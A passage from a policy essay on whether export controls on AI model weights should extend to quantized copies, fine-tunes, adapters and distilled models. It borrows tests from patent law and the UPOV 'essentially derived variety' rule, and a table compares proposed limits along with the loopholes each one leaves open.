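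A condition in an export licence would avoid the copyright problem, because the government could punish a breach whether or not anybody owned the weights, but it would still not bind anyone who was not a party to the licence. Some legislators want to build on companies' private terms instead. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in principle but argues that its definition of model extraction is too broad and relies heavily on violations of terms of service. The worry is reasonable, because a company could then widen the effect of a federal law by editing its own terms.

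### Tests from patents and plant breeding

Two older areas of law have had to decide when a product is too far removed from its origin for the original restrictions to apply. In 1988 Congress extended US patents on manufacturing processes to cover imported goods made abroad with those processes. The patent stops applying once later processes have "materially changed" the product or it has become a "trivial and nonessential component" of another product.

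The federal patent appeals court considered material change in *Eli Lilly v. American Cyanamid* (1996). Lilly held a patent on a process for making a chemical used to produce the antibiotic cefaclor. Foreign manufacturers turned the chemical into cefaclor in several more steps, and the court treated this as a material change, even though the chemical had hardly any other commercial use. A finished product can therefore depend completely on a patented process and still fall outside the patent.

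A change to a model would end inherited control only if it were material to the reason for control. Medical fine-tuning may greatly improve a model's answers about drug doses but leave its ability to attack networks untouched, so the medical fine-tune should stay under control. The 4-bit copy should even more clearly stay under control, because rounding the weights changes nothing material. The exception for trivial components would sensibly exclude the web-text model from control, because that model would be much the same if its developer had deleted all the parent's answers from the training data.

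The student model would probably be outside the patent rule. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), the same court held that the rule covers physical goods, not information obtained with a patented research method. Taken literally, that holding would exclude weights as well, so the patent rule is useful as a drafting template but gives BIS no authority.

Plant breeders faced a problem much closer to that of the 4-bit copy. Under older rules, someone could take a protected variety of rose, select a mutant with a slightly different colour, and sell it as a new variety without owing the original breeder anything. The 1991 version of the UPOV Convention, the main treaty on breeders' rights, extended those rights to "essentially derived" varieties. A variety qualifies if its breeder derived it predominantly from the original and it keeps the original's essential characteristics, except for differences caused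 by the derivation.

The rule applies only if a new plant meets tests of both descent and characteristics. The original breeder's rights also cover a variety derived from a derived variety, but the breeder of the intermediate variety gets no similar rights over it. Otherwise, breeders may freely use protected varieties to create new ones.

Applied to models, this test would cover the 4-bit copy, the medical fine-tune and a 4-bit copy of that fine-tune. In the chain of borrowed text, it would exclude B, because 20 per cent is not predominant, and also C and D. It would probably exclude the student for the same reason, even if the student had learned one dangerous skill very well. Some seed-industry guidelines shift the burden of proof to the newer breeder when two varieties are genetically similar enough. A close match between weights could similarly create a presumption of descent.

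The weak point is the word "predominantly". Somebody could merge a controlled model with others so that it supplied less than half of the result, and the merged model might still have the ability the control was meant to restrict. Export officials also usually have to decide before the file is exported, while plant breeders can spend years arguing over a flower's visible characteristics.

### The limits compared

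In the table, "covered" means that the model still inherits the parent's control. Each row starts from full inheritance and applies one limit.

| Limit | 4-bit copy | Medical fine-tune | Adapter alone | Student on purchased answers | Web-text model | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent supplied over 10% of the training | Covered | Covered | Arguable | Free | Free | Mix in other text, or start from a trained model |
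| Free once the maker adds a third more training | Covered | Covered | Covered, if it counts as a modification | Free, since it modifies nothing | Free | Pad the training |
| Free after two years | Covered until then | Covered until then | Covered until then | Covered until then | Covered until then | Wait |
| One generation only | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Make a trivial version in between |
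| Free below a capability floor | Covered | Probably covered | Testable only with the parent | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | Hide a skill, or submit near-identical versions |
| Free on publication | Covered until published | Covered until published | Covered until published | Covered, if the answers stay private | Free | Post the weights or answers online |
| Listed buyers only | Covered for those buyers | Covered for those buyers | Covered for those buyers | Covered for those buyers | Covered for those buyers | Sell through an unlisted company |
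| Promise made in advance | Covered | Covered | Covered, if the contract names adapters | Covered, if the terms include students | Free | Resell to somebody who promised nothing |
| Material change, as in patent law | Covered | Probably covered | Arguable | Probably free | Free | Retrain until the change looks material |
| Essential derivation, as in plant law | Covered | Covered | Arguable | Probably free | Free | Merge until the parent is a minority |

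Adapters are hard to classify in nearly every row because most of these tests are written for complete products. A drafter could avoid this by treating an adapter as part of whatever model it needs to run. The control on the parent's weights would then cover buyers who lack the parent. For a buyer who has it lawfully, officials would have to ask whether the adapter adds a capability that the original licence did not allow for. An adapter for medical records would usually raise no concern, but one that enabled the parent to attack hospital networks would, and officials could not tell the two apart by their ancestry.
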